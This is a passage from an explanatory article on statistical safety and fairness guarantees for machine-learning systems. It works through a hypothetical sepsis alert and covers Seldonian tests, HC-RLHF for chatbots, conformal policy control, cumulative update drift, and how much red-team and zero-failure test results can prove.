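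The gap is harder to bound because it depends on two uncertain rates. B's true rate may be higher than the observed 12%, and A's may be lower than the observed 10%. The developers assign 0.025, half of the accepted failure probability, to each possibility. The margins are then 4.8 points for A and 9.6 points for B, so the upper bound on the gap is 2 + 4.8 + 9.6 = 16.4 points, which exceeds the 5 points the second requirement allows. A normal approximation, which is nearly the same as the t-test for samples of this size, also gives a bound above the limit.

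| | Observed | Upper bound (Hoeffding) | Upper bound (normal approximation) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 10.4% | 14.3% | 12.0% | 15% |
| B's miss rate minus A's | 2 points | 16.4 points | 6.2 points | 5 points |

The algorithm returns NSF because 200 cases from group B are too few to rule out a gap of more than 5 points. This doesn't mean that the alert is unfair to group B, since the observed gap is well within the limit and the true gap could be zero.

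Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference between the two rates, lowers the bound from 16.4 points to 11.7, which is still far too high. The developers mainly need more cases. If the observed gap stayed at 2 points and the groups were the same size, the alert would pass with about 8,200 cases per group using separate Hoeffding bounds, or about 590 using the normal approximation. If 5% of group B's patients develop sepsis, the developers would need to follow about 164,000 or 11,800 patients in that group, respectively. Even then, a model whose true gap is 2 points would pass only about half the time, because the observed gap would exceed 2 points by chance in the other half.

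The extra cases also have to come from group B. Under the normal approximation, the alert would fail the test even with unlimited data on group A, because the uncertainty about B alone puts the bound at 5.8 points. With the 800 A cases they already have, the developers would need about 480 cases from group B to pass.

They may also be tempted to relax the test. With a δ of 0.12 and the normal approximation, the alert would pass on the same 1,000 cases. The hospital could have chosen that δ at the start if it was willing to accept the greater risk. If it changes δ after seeing the result, the new value no longer describes the chance of approving an unacceptable alert.

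### What to do when there is no solution

The algorithm can return "No Solution Found" (NSF) because there is too little data or because the limits conflict. A user who requires fairness measures that can't all hold at once will get NSF almost every time, however much data they have. The basic algorithm doesn't identify which problem caused the result, and Thomas and colleagues list explaining an NSF result as a task for future research.

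An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy every limit, but *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) notes that such an algorithm "is of no value". The paper applies the same constraint to data that other developers will later use to train models. It adds that there may be no useful algorithm that can give the guarantee when the dataset, the permitted gap and δ are all very small.

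The framework defines NSF as acceptable behaviour. That is sensible when the new model would only improve on a good existing system, since the user can keep the old one. It is more doubtful for the alert. Suppose the hospital has no alert and its staff recognise 70% of sepsis cases in time. The rejected model caught 88% of the cases in group B. If the hospital insists on proof that the alert doesn't serve group B much worse than group A, it may leave patients in both groups worse off than they would be with the alert. The hospital could reasonably trial the alert while it collects more cases, but it should then say that the alert hasn't been shown to meet the fairness requirement.

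Developers can sometimes compromise between an old model and a new one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a system known to be safe with an untested one that performs better. It limits how much more likely any action can be under the combined system than under the safe one, and uses data from the safe system to set that limit. Depending on the limit, the combined system can behave like the safe system, like the new one, or somewhere in between. The safety guarantee covers the average rate of violations and assumes that the system's surroundings stay the same.

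### The experiments of 2019

The team tested the framework on the two problems from their earlier paper, predicting grades and adjusting insulin. In both cases they used quasi-Seldonian algorithms based on the t-test.

The data covered 43,303 students in Brazil, with nine exam scores for each and their average grades over three semesters on a four-point scale. With the three standard methods, the gap in men's favour was 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. A penalty with λ at 0.1 reduced the gap only to 0.26. With λ at 1 it fell to 0.04, but it would probably still exceed the limit of 0.05 more than 5% of the time. The three quasi-Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 and never returned NSF, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

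These figures show that the method can remove a real gap with little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence about δ, because the guarantee concerns what would happen with fresh data. The researchers predicted each student's grade after training on all the other students' data, so the 43,303 training runs used almost identical data.

A second experiment on the same students tested this better. The algorithms had to predict whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0 under each of five fairness definitions: demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds, equal false positive rates and the 80% rule. For each definition and training set size, Thomas and colleagues drew 250 random samples, trained the algorithms on each one and checked the resulting models on a larger set of other students.

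The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. The comparison included ordinary classifiers and two methods designed for fairness, Microsoft's Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints. Both fairness methods broke the limit too often under at least one definition, and with small training sets they often did so even under definitions they were built for. In exchange for their reliability, the Seldonian algorithms often returned NSF and were less accurate when data were scarce, but with enough data they came close to the best of the other methods.

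The comparison was somewhat lopsided because neither rival algorithm was built to handle all five definitions, and neither has the option of returning no model. The limits were also loose. For equal opportunity, miss rates could differ by 20 percentage points, four times what the invented hospital allows. A tighter limit would have required far more data.

The insulin experiment used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. People with type 1 diabetes often use a calculator to decide how much insulin to inject before a meal. The calculator relies on two personal settings, one for how much carbohydrate a unit of insulin covers and one for how far a unit lowers blood sugar. A doctor picks a plausible range for each. In the simulation, the calculator used a random pair of settings from those ranges each day. The algorithm then considered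 27 narrower ranges and estimated how each would perform, mainly from the days when the settings fell inside it. It could recommend a new range only if there was 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not get worse.

In the 200 trials, all on one simulated adult, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm sometimes found a safe improvement with a month of data, and always did with about six months. A similar algorithm without the limit needed about 75 days of data before its changes were safe about 95% of the time. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to recommend changes frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay in this case. The team got similar results on ten simulated adults, but stressed that neither algorithm was ready for real patients.

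### From research code to use

In 2023 the team released free software for building such systems. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes its three parts: an engine that trains and tests models, a library that compares them with ordinary methods, and a graphical interface that lets people assemble limits from blocks such as "positive rate for men". In a demonstration on artificial house prices in two postal areas, the engine needed about 1,000 examples before it could return a model with similar accuracy in both areas. An ordinary regression always returned a model, but one that broke the limit every time.

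The engine works with neural networks and other models defined by a fixed set of adjustable numbers, but not with random forests, according to UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*. The same page lists later research, including defences against corrupted training data and computer-checked proofs of the guarantees. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) extends it to language models.

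There is no well-documented case of a hospital, bank or public agency using a Seldonian algorithm to make real decisions. The toolkit's website lists no such users, and the only users Hoag and colleagues mention are six groups of graduate students at their own university. A company might be using one without announcing it. But the evidence that these algorithms work comes from simulations and past records, and nobody has yet published results on how the guarantee holds up in a working hospital.

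### Where the guarantee stops

The insulin experiments show how a harm that nobody has written into g can go unnoticed. In the main experiment, the limit covered low blood sugar, and the new settings often increased the time the simulated patient spent with high blood sugar. Nothing in the output would have alerted a doctor to this. When Thomas and colleagues put the limit on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned NSF in every trial, which was correct because each of the 27 ranges either broke the new limit or did worse on the main objective. The sepsis alert's two limits likewise don't cover false alarms, so the developers have to include those in the objective or set a third limit.

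The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the safety data. Suppose that 80% of group B's sepsis cases are in older patients and the rest are in younger patients, and that the alert misses 10% of the older patients' cases and 20% of the younger patients' cases. Group B's miss rate is then 12%, as in the test. If a new maternity unit raises the younger share to 60%, group B's miss rate rises to 16% and the gap with group A grows from 2 points to 6, which exceeds the limit, even though the alert's miss rate within each age group has not changed.

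Researchers have developed versions for some of these changes. One version uses data from one city to train a model that stays fair in a second city with a different population. Another handles conditions that change over time. These methods require some information about the change, and the developers may not know about the maternity unit. Cases may also not be independent. If twenty patients catch the same infection on one ward, they provide less information than twenty unrelated cases would, so both formulas give margins that are too narrow.

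To run a fairness test, the developers must know which group each patient in the safety data belongs to. The model doesn't need this information. In the grades experiments, the model's only inputs were exam scores, and the algorithm used students' sex only to compute the gap. But hospitals often don't record ethnicity, and some patients decline to give it. A test that leaves these patients out doesn't protect them. Suppose 50 more patients from group B had sepsis but no group on record, and the alert missed 15 of them. Including them would raise B's observed miss rate from 12% to 15.6%, and the gap from 2 points to 5.6.

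Finally, after an NSF result, the developers may be tempted to adjust the model and run it on the same 1,000 cases again. Suppose they try ten models that are all slightly over the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tries were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Tries on the same data aren't independent, so the chance could be lower or higher, but at most ten times 5%, or 50%. If the developers also retrain the model to catch the test cases it missed, the chance could exceed 50%, because the safety data have become training data.

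The developers can avoid this by collecting new safety data for each try, or by deciding in advance how many tries they will allow and dividing δ among them. The insulin algorithm checked all 27 ranges against the same records, so it divided its δ of 5% into 28 parts, one for each range and one for the doctor's original settings. If the developers of the sepsis alert allowed ten tries, δ would fall to 0.005 per try. Under the normal approximation, they would need about 1,440 cases from each group instead of 590.

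## Applying such guarantees to language models and repeated updates

Doctors can later work out whether the sepsis alert was right to go off or stay silent. A chatbot writes text, and usually nobody records whether a reply did harm. If the hypothetical hospital wanted a chatbot to answer patients' questions, its developers would need a way to give each reply a numerical score before they could run a safety test.

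### Learning a score for harm

Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score r, and the developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well. In the usual formula, only the difference between the scores matters:

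Pr(people prefer reply 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the first reply scores two points more than the second, the model predicts that people will prefer it 88% of the time.

A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and these conflict when someone asks for help with something dangerous. In 2023 Josef Dai and colleagues separated them in a method called Safe RLHF. People judge each pair of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. Their judgments are used to train a reward model and a cost model, which gives more harmful replies higher scores. Training then maximizes the chatbot's reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. But Safe RLHF has no final test on new prompts, so a chatbot that meets the limit in training can still exceed it afterwards.

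*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (June 2025) adds a Seldonian safety test. The method, HC-RLHF, works like this:

1. Set aside some prompts for the safety test.
2. Use the other prompts to train the chatbot for high reward, under a cost limit that is deliberately stricter than the real one.
3. Have the finished chatbot answer the safety prompts, and score each answer with the cost model.
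4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost, using the t-test. Return the chatbot if the bound is within the real limit, and No Solution Found otherwise.

The stricter limit in the second step is needed because the test demands a margin. With δ at 0.1, a chatbot whose true average cost is exactly at the limit would fail about 90% of the time. During training, HC-RLHF therefore requires

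average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ limit

K is twice the final test's margin plus four times the margin for a single training batch, both measured in standard deviations. The researchers chose these multiples because they gave a good balance between safety and helpfulness.

### Thirty trials without a failure

The researchers tested HC-RLHF on three small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with δ set to 0.1. They then measured each trained model on a large separate dataset, and none of the 30 exceeded the limit.

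That is barely enough to support the claim. If the true failure rate were 9.5%, 30 trials in a row would still succeed 5% of the time, so the result puts an upper bound of about 9.5% on the rate with 95% confidence. Every chatbot also passed its safety test, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test catches an unsafe one.

In a second experiment, the researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five cost limits, from 0 down to −12, where lower is stricter. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the two strictest, −9 and −12. They ran only one trial per limit, so chance may have affected the results. The comparison also favours HC-RLHF because it is designed to aim below the limit. Safe RLHF might have met the limits with a slightly stricter target, but its users would have had to guess how much stricter.

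### An average score from a learned judge

HC-RLHF limits the average cost that its cost model assigns to responses on prompts like those in the safety test. This limit doesn't apply to individual responses, harm the cost model misses, or prompts unlike those in the test.

An average can hide rare but serious failures. If 99 replies score −10 and one scores +100, the average is −8.9, so the chatbot could still pass a test with a limit of −7. In the comparisons with Safe RLHF, between 1% and 3% of HC-RLHF's replies still scored as harmful. The hospital could limit the share of harmful replies instead, because the same kind of test works for a rate. With 4,000 safety prompts and δ at 0.1, Hoeffding's margin would be 1.7 percentage points.

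A more serious weakness is that the test uses new prompts but scores replies with the same cost model used in training. If the cost model wrongly rates some type of reply as harmless, the chatbot may learn to write more of them, and the test will also count them as harmless. δ covers only chance in the choice of prompts, not errors in the cost model. The health care algorithm that predicted costs had the same weakness.

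The researchers also had a different judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, compare replies to 100 new prompts. For one of the 3-billion-parameter models, it rated HC-RLHF's reply less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. This is encouraging, but with so few prompts the lead could be partly luck.

It is also unclear what a limit of 0 means. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, so adding ten points to every score would leave its predictions unchanged. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful replies up and those of harmless ones down. HC-RLHF drops these terms, so nothing in its training makes zero the boundary between harmful and harmless. The hospital would need people to read a sample of replies scored near the limit and decide whether they are acceptable.

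The guarantee doesn't cover each group separately either. A chatbot that gives dangerous answers mainly in one language could still pass the test because of its overall average, and the cost limit wouldn't necessarily reveal that it refuses one group's harmless questions more often. The hospital could set a limit for each group if it had enough prompts from each. The proof also assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release. People who want harmful answers will rephrase their requests until one works, so prompts that were rare in the test may become common.

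### Limiting a model that someone else trained

Suppose the hospital already has a cautious chatbot that it trusts, and a vendor offers a more helpful one. A safety test can accept or reject the new chatbot, while conformal policy control, a method from Prinster and colleagues, can make it usable by limiting how far its behaviour departs from the cautious one's.

In this invented example, a patient's question has three possible replies. The cap, β (beta), limits how many times more likely a reply can be than under the cautious chatbot. It applies before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%.

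| Reply | Cautious chatbot | New chatbot | New, β = 5 | New, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please ask your doctor" | 90% | 20% | 29% | 25% |
| Specific and correct advice | 9% | 50% | 64% | 62.5% |
| Specific but wrong advice | 1% | 30% | 7% | 12.5% |

With β at 5, the cap lowers the probability of correct advice from 50% to 45% and of wrong advice from 30% to 5%. The probabilities of the three replies then add up to 70%, and rescaling them to 100% gives the figures in the table. The capped chatbot gives correct advice far more often than the cautious one, and wrong advice far less often than the new one.

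The hospital doesn't know these error rates in advance, so staff label a sample of the cautious chatbot's past replies as right or wrong. For any cap, the software estimates the share of wrong replies by giving more weight to the labelled replies that the capped chatbot would produce more often. As a precaution, it adds one imaginary future reply to the estimate and counts it as wrong. The software starts with a very small cap and raises it until the estimate would exceed the hospital's limit. With a limit of 10%, the cap in this example would end up slightly below 7.8.

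Searching the caps in order and stopping at the first one that fails makes the software less likely to choose a cap whose risk it has underestimated. It would tend to choose such a cap if it estimated the risk for every cap and took the largest one that looked safe. The proof covers the cap that the software finally chooses.

In use, the new chatbot drafts a reply, and the software accepts or rejects it at random, with probabilities that produce the capped distribution. If the software rejects the reply, the chatbot drafts another. With β at 5, the software would accept the wrong advice one time in six and the request to see a doctor every time.

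Prinster and colleagues tried the method on a small language model that proposed sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial task that imitates protein design. A violation was a sequence that broke the task's rules. Without control, the violation rate quickly rose above 80%. The method let the researchers choose the rate, and moderate limits, above 60%, gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another artificial search task, they set the limit at 40%. The controlled version stayed below it in all three settings, while a standard method went above it. Such limits are sensible when a violation wastes an attempt in a simulation, but they are far too loose for medical advice.

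Conformal policy control also differs from a Seldonian algorithm in that it limits the expected violation rate, averaged over the calibration data a user might collect. If ten hospitals each set a limit of 5%, nine could have a rate of 2% and the tenth 32%, because the average would still be 5%. A Seldonian algorithm with the same limit and a δ of 0.05 would return a model with a rate above 5% at most one time in twenty, but it wouldn't limit how far above 5% that model's rate could be. Neither guarantee is always stronger, though a hospital with only one chatbot would probably care more about the Seldonian one.

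The proof also adds to the limit a small allowance that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The calculation needs the probability of each reply under both chatbots, which a vendor may not supply. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* can also start from policies that someone else trained, but it only tests them and picks the best one that passes, dividing δ among the candidates.

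### Uses that nobody has planned yet

Developers often build models on a representation, a list of numbers that an earlier model computes from a record or a text. The hospital could share representations of its patients' records with other teams before those teams have built their models, so it couldn't test the models first. The teams might use the representations to predict sepsis, readmission or an outcome nobody has considered yet.

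*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (October 2025) describes FRG, a method that aims to cover all such models at once. FRG measures fairness by demographic parity (equal rates of positive decisions across groups). A later model that sees only the representation can treat the groups differently only if the representation contains information about group membership. The developers therefore train an adversary, a model that tries to guess each patient's group from the representation.

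Suppose the adversary answers "B" for 54% of B patients and 48% of A patients, a gap of 6 percentage points. If no adversary could produce a larger gap, then no yes-or-no model built on this representation can have a larger gap between the groups, whatever it predicts. FRG therefore applies the usual safety test to the adversary's gap.

The researchers tested FRG on three datasets about income and health. For each limit, they trained it 20 times with δ at 0.1. It stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a representation in at least 90%. Several earlier methods met the limit on the data used to tune them but often broke it on new data. As with HC-RLHF, the number of runs is small for such a claim, because even 20 runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

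The guarantee depends on having the best possible adversary. In practice, the developers train an adversary and hope it is close to the best, so someone with a better one could find a larger gap. The guarantee also no longer holds if a later team adds other data about the patients, such as their postcodes.

Demographic parity is a poor choice for sepsis, since even a perfect alert violates it when one group has a higher rate of sepsis than the other. An alert that goes off equally often in both groups could still miss many more cases in group B than in group A. The researchers describe extensions to equal opportunity and equalised odds, but they tested the guarantee only for demographic parity. FRG seems most useful where the goal is equal rates of positive decisions.

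### How small losses add up

Developers usually keep updating a system after they release it. Some language-model systems now repeatedly revise their own instructions, using a rule to choose which revisions to keep. Even if every revision passes its test, the system can end up much worse for some users.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the developers of the hypothetical sepsis alert know its true miss rates. They accept an update if it lowers the overall miss rate and doesn't raise either group's miss rate by more than 2 percentage points compared with the current version. Group A has 80% of the sepsis cases. Each update lowers A's miss rate by 1 point and raises B's by 2 points.

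| Version | Group A misses | Group B misses | Overall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 12% | 10.4% | 2 points |
| Update 1 | 9% | 14% | 10.0% | 5 points |
| Update 2 | 8% | 16% | 9.6% | 8 points |
| Update 3 | 7% | 18% | 9.2% | 11 points |
| Update 4 | 6% | 20% | 8.8% | 14 points |
| Update 5 | 5% | 22% | 8.4% | 17 points |

All five updates pass. The overall miss rate falls each time, but the alert now misses nearly twice as many of group B's cases as it did at the start. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever a rule compares each update only with its predecessor. If the rule allows a loss of η (eta) per update, a group's total loss can reach kη after k updates.

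The remedy is to compare every update with the original version. Group B's miss rate must then stay at or below 14%, so the developers accept the first update and reject the second. Retesting the hospital's 5-point limit on the gap at each update would also lead them to reject the second update, because that limit doesn't move when the alert changes.

A stricter rule compares each group's result with the best that group has ever had. Hamm and Zhang illustrate the difference with a system that handles two kinds of task. Its score on the first rises from 50% to 80%, and later updates then lower that score to improve the second. The first score ends at 32.5% if the rule compares each update only with the previous version, 49.6% if it compares with the original, and 78.1% if it compares with the best result so far. The average over both tasks falls as the first score is better protected, ending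 at 65.0%, 57.8% and 45.8% respectively.

With real data the developers have only estimates. If every estimate is within ε (epsilon) of the truth, a fixed baseline limits the true loss to η + 2ε, however many updates they accept. The error counts twice because the test may underrate the original and overrate the update. When the developers draw fresh test cases for each update, Hamm and Zhang's bound on the error is

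ε = √( ln(2Km/δ) / 2n )

where K is the number of groups, m the number of versions under test, n the number of cases per group and δ the accepted failure probability for that update. For five updates with 95% confidence overall, δ is 0.01 each. With 200 new cases from group B each time, ε is about 13 points, so a tolerance of 2 points guarantees only that B's miss rate rises by no more than 28. Getting ε down to 1 point would take about 33,000 cases per group for every update.

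The developers need less test data if they reuse one hidden test set, as long as whoever proposes the updates learns only whether each one passed. For 50 proposals of which at most five pass, Hamm and Zhang's formula requires about 3.2 times as many cases as a single fresh set would, which is still far fewer than 50 fresh sets would require.

In practice, developers will probably use smaller samples and give up the formal guarantee. Hamm and Zhang simulated this smaller-sample approach with 100 test items per task category, in systems where improving one category often worsened another. When the rule compared each update with the previous version, at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20% to 58% of runs. With either fixed baseline, this happened in fewer than 1% of runs.

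In another experiment, a small language model rewrote its own instructions for six kinds of mathematical problem. When the rule used only the average score, the score in at least one category fell more than 20 points below its starting value in 13 of 30 runs. In one of these runs, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on simple geometry from 29% to 8%. Later edits repaired the damage in all 13 runs, so testing only the final version would have missed it. People using the system in the meantime would have had the worse version.

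No category fell that far in any of the 30 runs with a fixed baseline, or in any of the 15 runs that compared each edit with the previous version. Those 15 runs accepted only about four edits each, too few for losses to build up, so the evidence for gradual decline comes from the proof and the simulations.

A baseline protects only what the developers measure. Hamm and Zhang point out that if several safeguards prevent the same failure, an update can remove one of them without changing any score. In the invented hospital, an update might delete the fallback that pages a nurse when the laboratory feed breaks. Both groups' miss rates would stay the same as long as the feed works, so the developers have to check separately that the fallback is still there.

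## Testing before release and how much the results prove

The safety test in a Seldonian algorithm counts misses among patients whose records the hospital already has. It can't show whether nurses will act on the alert, or what the software does when the laboratory feed breaks. Developers therefore need other tests, and they need to know how much a good result from each one proves.

### What each kind of test can find

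The safety test uses held-out data, which are records not used in training. A stronger version runs the alert silently on current patients, computing scores that staff never see. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated Epic's sepsis model this way. Silent testing exposes the alert to late and missing results as they occur, but it doesn't measure how staff would respond.

Records contain few examples of rare situations, so testers also construct them. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how this works for self-driving cars. Testers take traffic situations from databases, simulate many variations of them, and use a test track or public road to check that the simulator is realistic. They can then estimate the total risk by adding up, over all the situations,

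how often it occurs × probability of a crash × severity of the injuries

The same approach would suit the hypothetical sepsis alert. Suppose the laboratory feed is down for 1 in 1,000 patients who develop sepsis. The developers cut the feed in copies of 1,000 past sepsis records, and the alert misses 400 of those cases. Feed failures would then lead to misses in 0.04% of all sepsis cases, which ordinary records would hardly have revealed. But the total risk estimate leaves out any situation that nobody thought of, and Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of possible traffic situations virtually infinite.

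Neither method shows much about how a chatbot responds to people who are trying to make it misbehave. In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or other AI models search for inputs that cause a failure. A single reproducible failure proves that the system can fail that way. But the share of attacks that succeed is not the failure rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose their prompts to cause failures.

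A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the strength of this evidence depends on how often the same attack succeeds against safe and unsafe systems. If an attack breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a failure lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, even five independent failures lower the odds by a factor of less than eight. Readers therefore need both success rates to interpret a red team's results.

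Finding out whether the alert helps patients requires a trial in the real setting. The hospital could switch the alert on in randomly chosen wards, then compare how soon patients get antibiotics and how many die. Accuracy figures are a poor substitute because staff may ignore the alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary also describes TREWS, a sepsis alert that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. A prospective trial at several hospitals found lower sepsis mortality and earlier antibiotics with TREWS, but the two systems differ in too many ways to credit any one difference.

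Trials are slow and expose patients to an alert that may not work. They also make the miss rate harder to measure, because the alert changes what staff do. Wong and colleagues point out that alerts may lead staff to order more cultures and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could look more accurate than it was. An alert can also make the model look less accurate. If it gets a patient treated so early that they never meet the definition, it counts as a false alarm.

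### The rule of three

Suppose a test produces no failures at all. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its bounds are slightly high for small tests. It gives 15% after 20 clean trials and 6% after 50, while the exact bounds in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, are 13.9% and 5.8%. After 1,000 clean trials, it gives 0.3%, far below the 3.9% from Hoeffding's inequality.

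Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the second limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

Developers can plan a larger test that allows some failures. If they allow one, they need about 47,000 trials to show the same limit of 1 in 10,000. They have to decide this before testing starts. If they add 17,000 trials only after seeing a failure, the system gets a second chance to pass, which the calculation doesn't account for.

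Kaur asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. A clean result on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. If a chatbot's harm rate is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the rate is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance.

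### Small groups need large tests

Suppose developers want to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for a group that makes up 2% of cases. They need 3,000 trials from that group without a failure. If they don't select cases by group, they have to run about 150,000 trials to get that many.

If the system passed all 150,000 tests, that would put its overall failure rate below 1 in 50,000. But the remaining failures could all fall on the small group, whose failure rate could then still be 1 in 1,000.

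Chatbot testers can save effort by writing 3,000 prompts for the small group directly, but a hospital can't create more patients from that group. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second model silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in the Mass General Brigham health system. Among patients whose race was recorded as multiracial or other, only 36 developed sepsis under the most inclusive of three definitions, and 10 under the strictest. Even if an alert caught every case, its true miss rate in that group could be as high as 8% based on 36 cases, or 26% based on 10.

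### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by then.

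That was the optimistic case, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish the death rate before release, although a few million miles could be enough to establish the injury rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo's cars have since driven more than 220 million miles, but as a working taxi service, so this evidence came too late to inform the decision to release them.

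### When 1,000 prompts are worth 208

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but in chatbot test sets they often aren't. Suppose testers write 50 templates and fill each one with 20 sets of details, making 1,000 prompts. If the chatbot handles one prompt from a template well, it will probably handle the other 19 well too, so they add little information.

The within-template correlation ρ (rho) measures this. It is 0 if results from the same template are unrelated, and 1 if they are always the same. With k prompts per template, n prompts are worth about as many independent ones as

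n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 208, independent prompts. If the test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.4%, nearly five times the 0.3% that the testers might have reported.

More prompts from the same templates add little evidence. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same template, 50 templates can never provide more evidence than 250 independent prompts, however many prompts the testers generate. Paraphrases have the same problem. An experiment in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 7,725 prompts, consisting of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If results for paraphrases of the same query also had a correlation of 0.2, these prompts would provide about as much evidence as 1,330 independent ones.

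Repeated attempts at one task are another common source of dependence. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audits zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. One of OpenAI's results came from running a single task many times. One of Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google Gemini report gave between 5 and 30 attempts per task, depending on difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly in the rule of three. Some results have no count, and a "0%" without one may be rounded. The audit covered only one document per developer, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

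Test results may not be independent, because robot trials can share an operator or a setup and one patient may return to hospital several times. Dutta and colleagues allowed for this by treating each patient's visits as a cluster when they calculated their margins of error. Tuttle and colleagues had the same problem, with 31,951 stays from 25,760 patients, but to a lesser degree than a chatbot tester with 50 templates.

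### Errors by the grader

Testers also have to decide whether each trial was a failure. For chatbots, they often use another language model to do this, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies.

Suppose the grader catches 80% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of harmless ones (its specificity). It flags 3% of a chatbot's replies. If p is the true rate of harmful replies, then

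0.80p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.03

and p is about 1.3%. In 1,000 replies, around 13 are harmful and the grader catches 10 of them. It also flags 20 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

Suppose the grader is worse at judging replies in another dialect, where its specificity is only 95%. The chatbot's true rate of harmful replies is still 1.3%, but the grader flags 6%. The developers would conclude that the chatbot is twice as dangerous for speakers of that dialect, although the difference comes entirely from the grader's errors. A grader that missed more harmful replies in the second dialect could also hide a real difference.

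The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from each group and calculate the grader's error rates for each group separately. The sample has to be fairly large. If the specificity in the first dialect were 97% instead of 98%, the same 3% flag rate would be consistent with no harmful replies. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point takes about 750 harmless replies per group.

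Real graders can disagree by more than this. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models judge the replies of 21 models, including the two judges themselves. The judges' estimates of how often each model refused harmless requests had a correlation of 0.99, but their estimates of how often it complied with harmful requests had a correlation of only 0.36. One judge put Llama 3.1 8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests at 0.11%, and the other put it at 1.12%. Most of the disagreement was over replies that gave some help along with a warning or disclaimer.

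One of the researchers then read 50 cases in which the judges disagreed, and agreed with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those add up to 88, which is possible only if the study measured the researcher's agreement more loosely than the judges' disagreement. The check therefore doesn't show which judge was more accurate. A developer with a limit of 0.5% would pass this model under one judge and fail it under the other, and testing more prompts would not change that.

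### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

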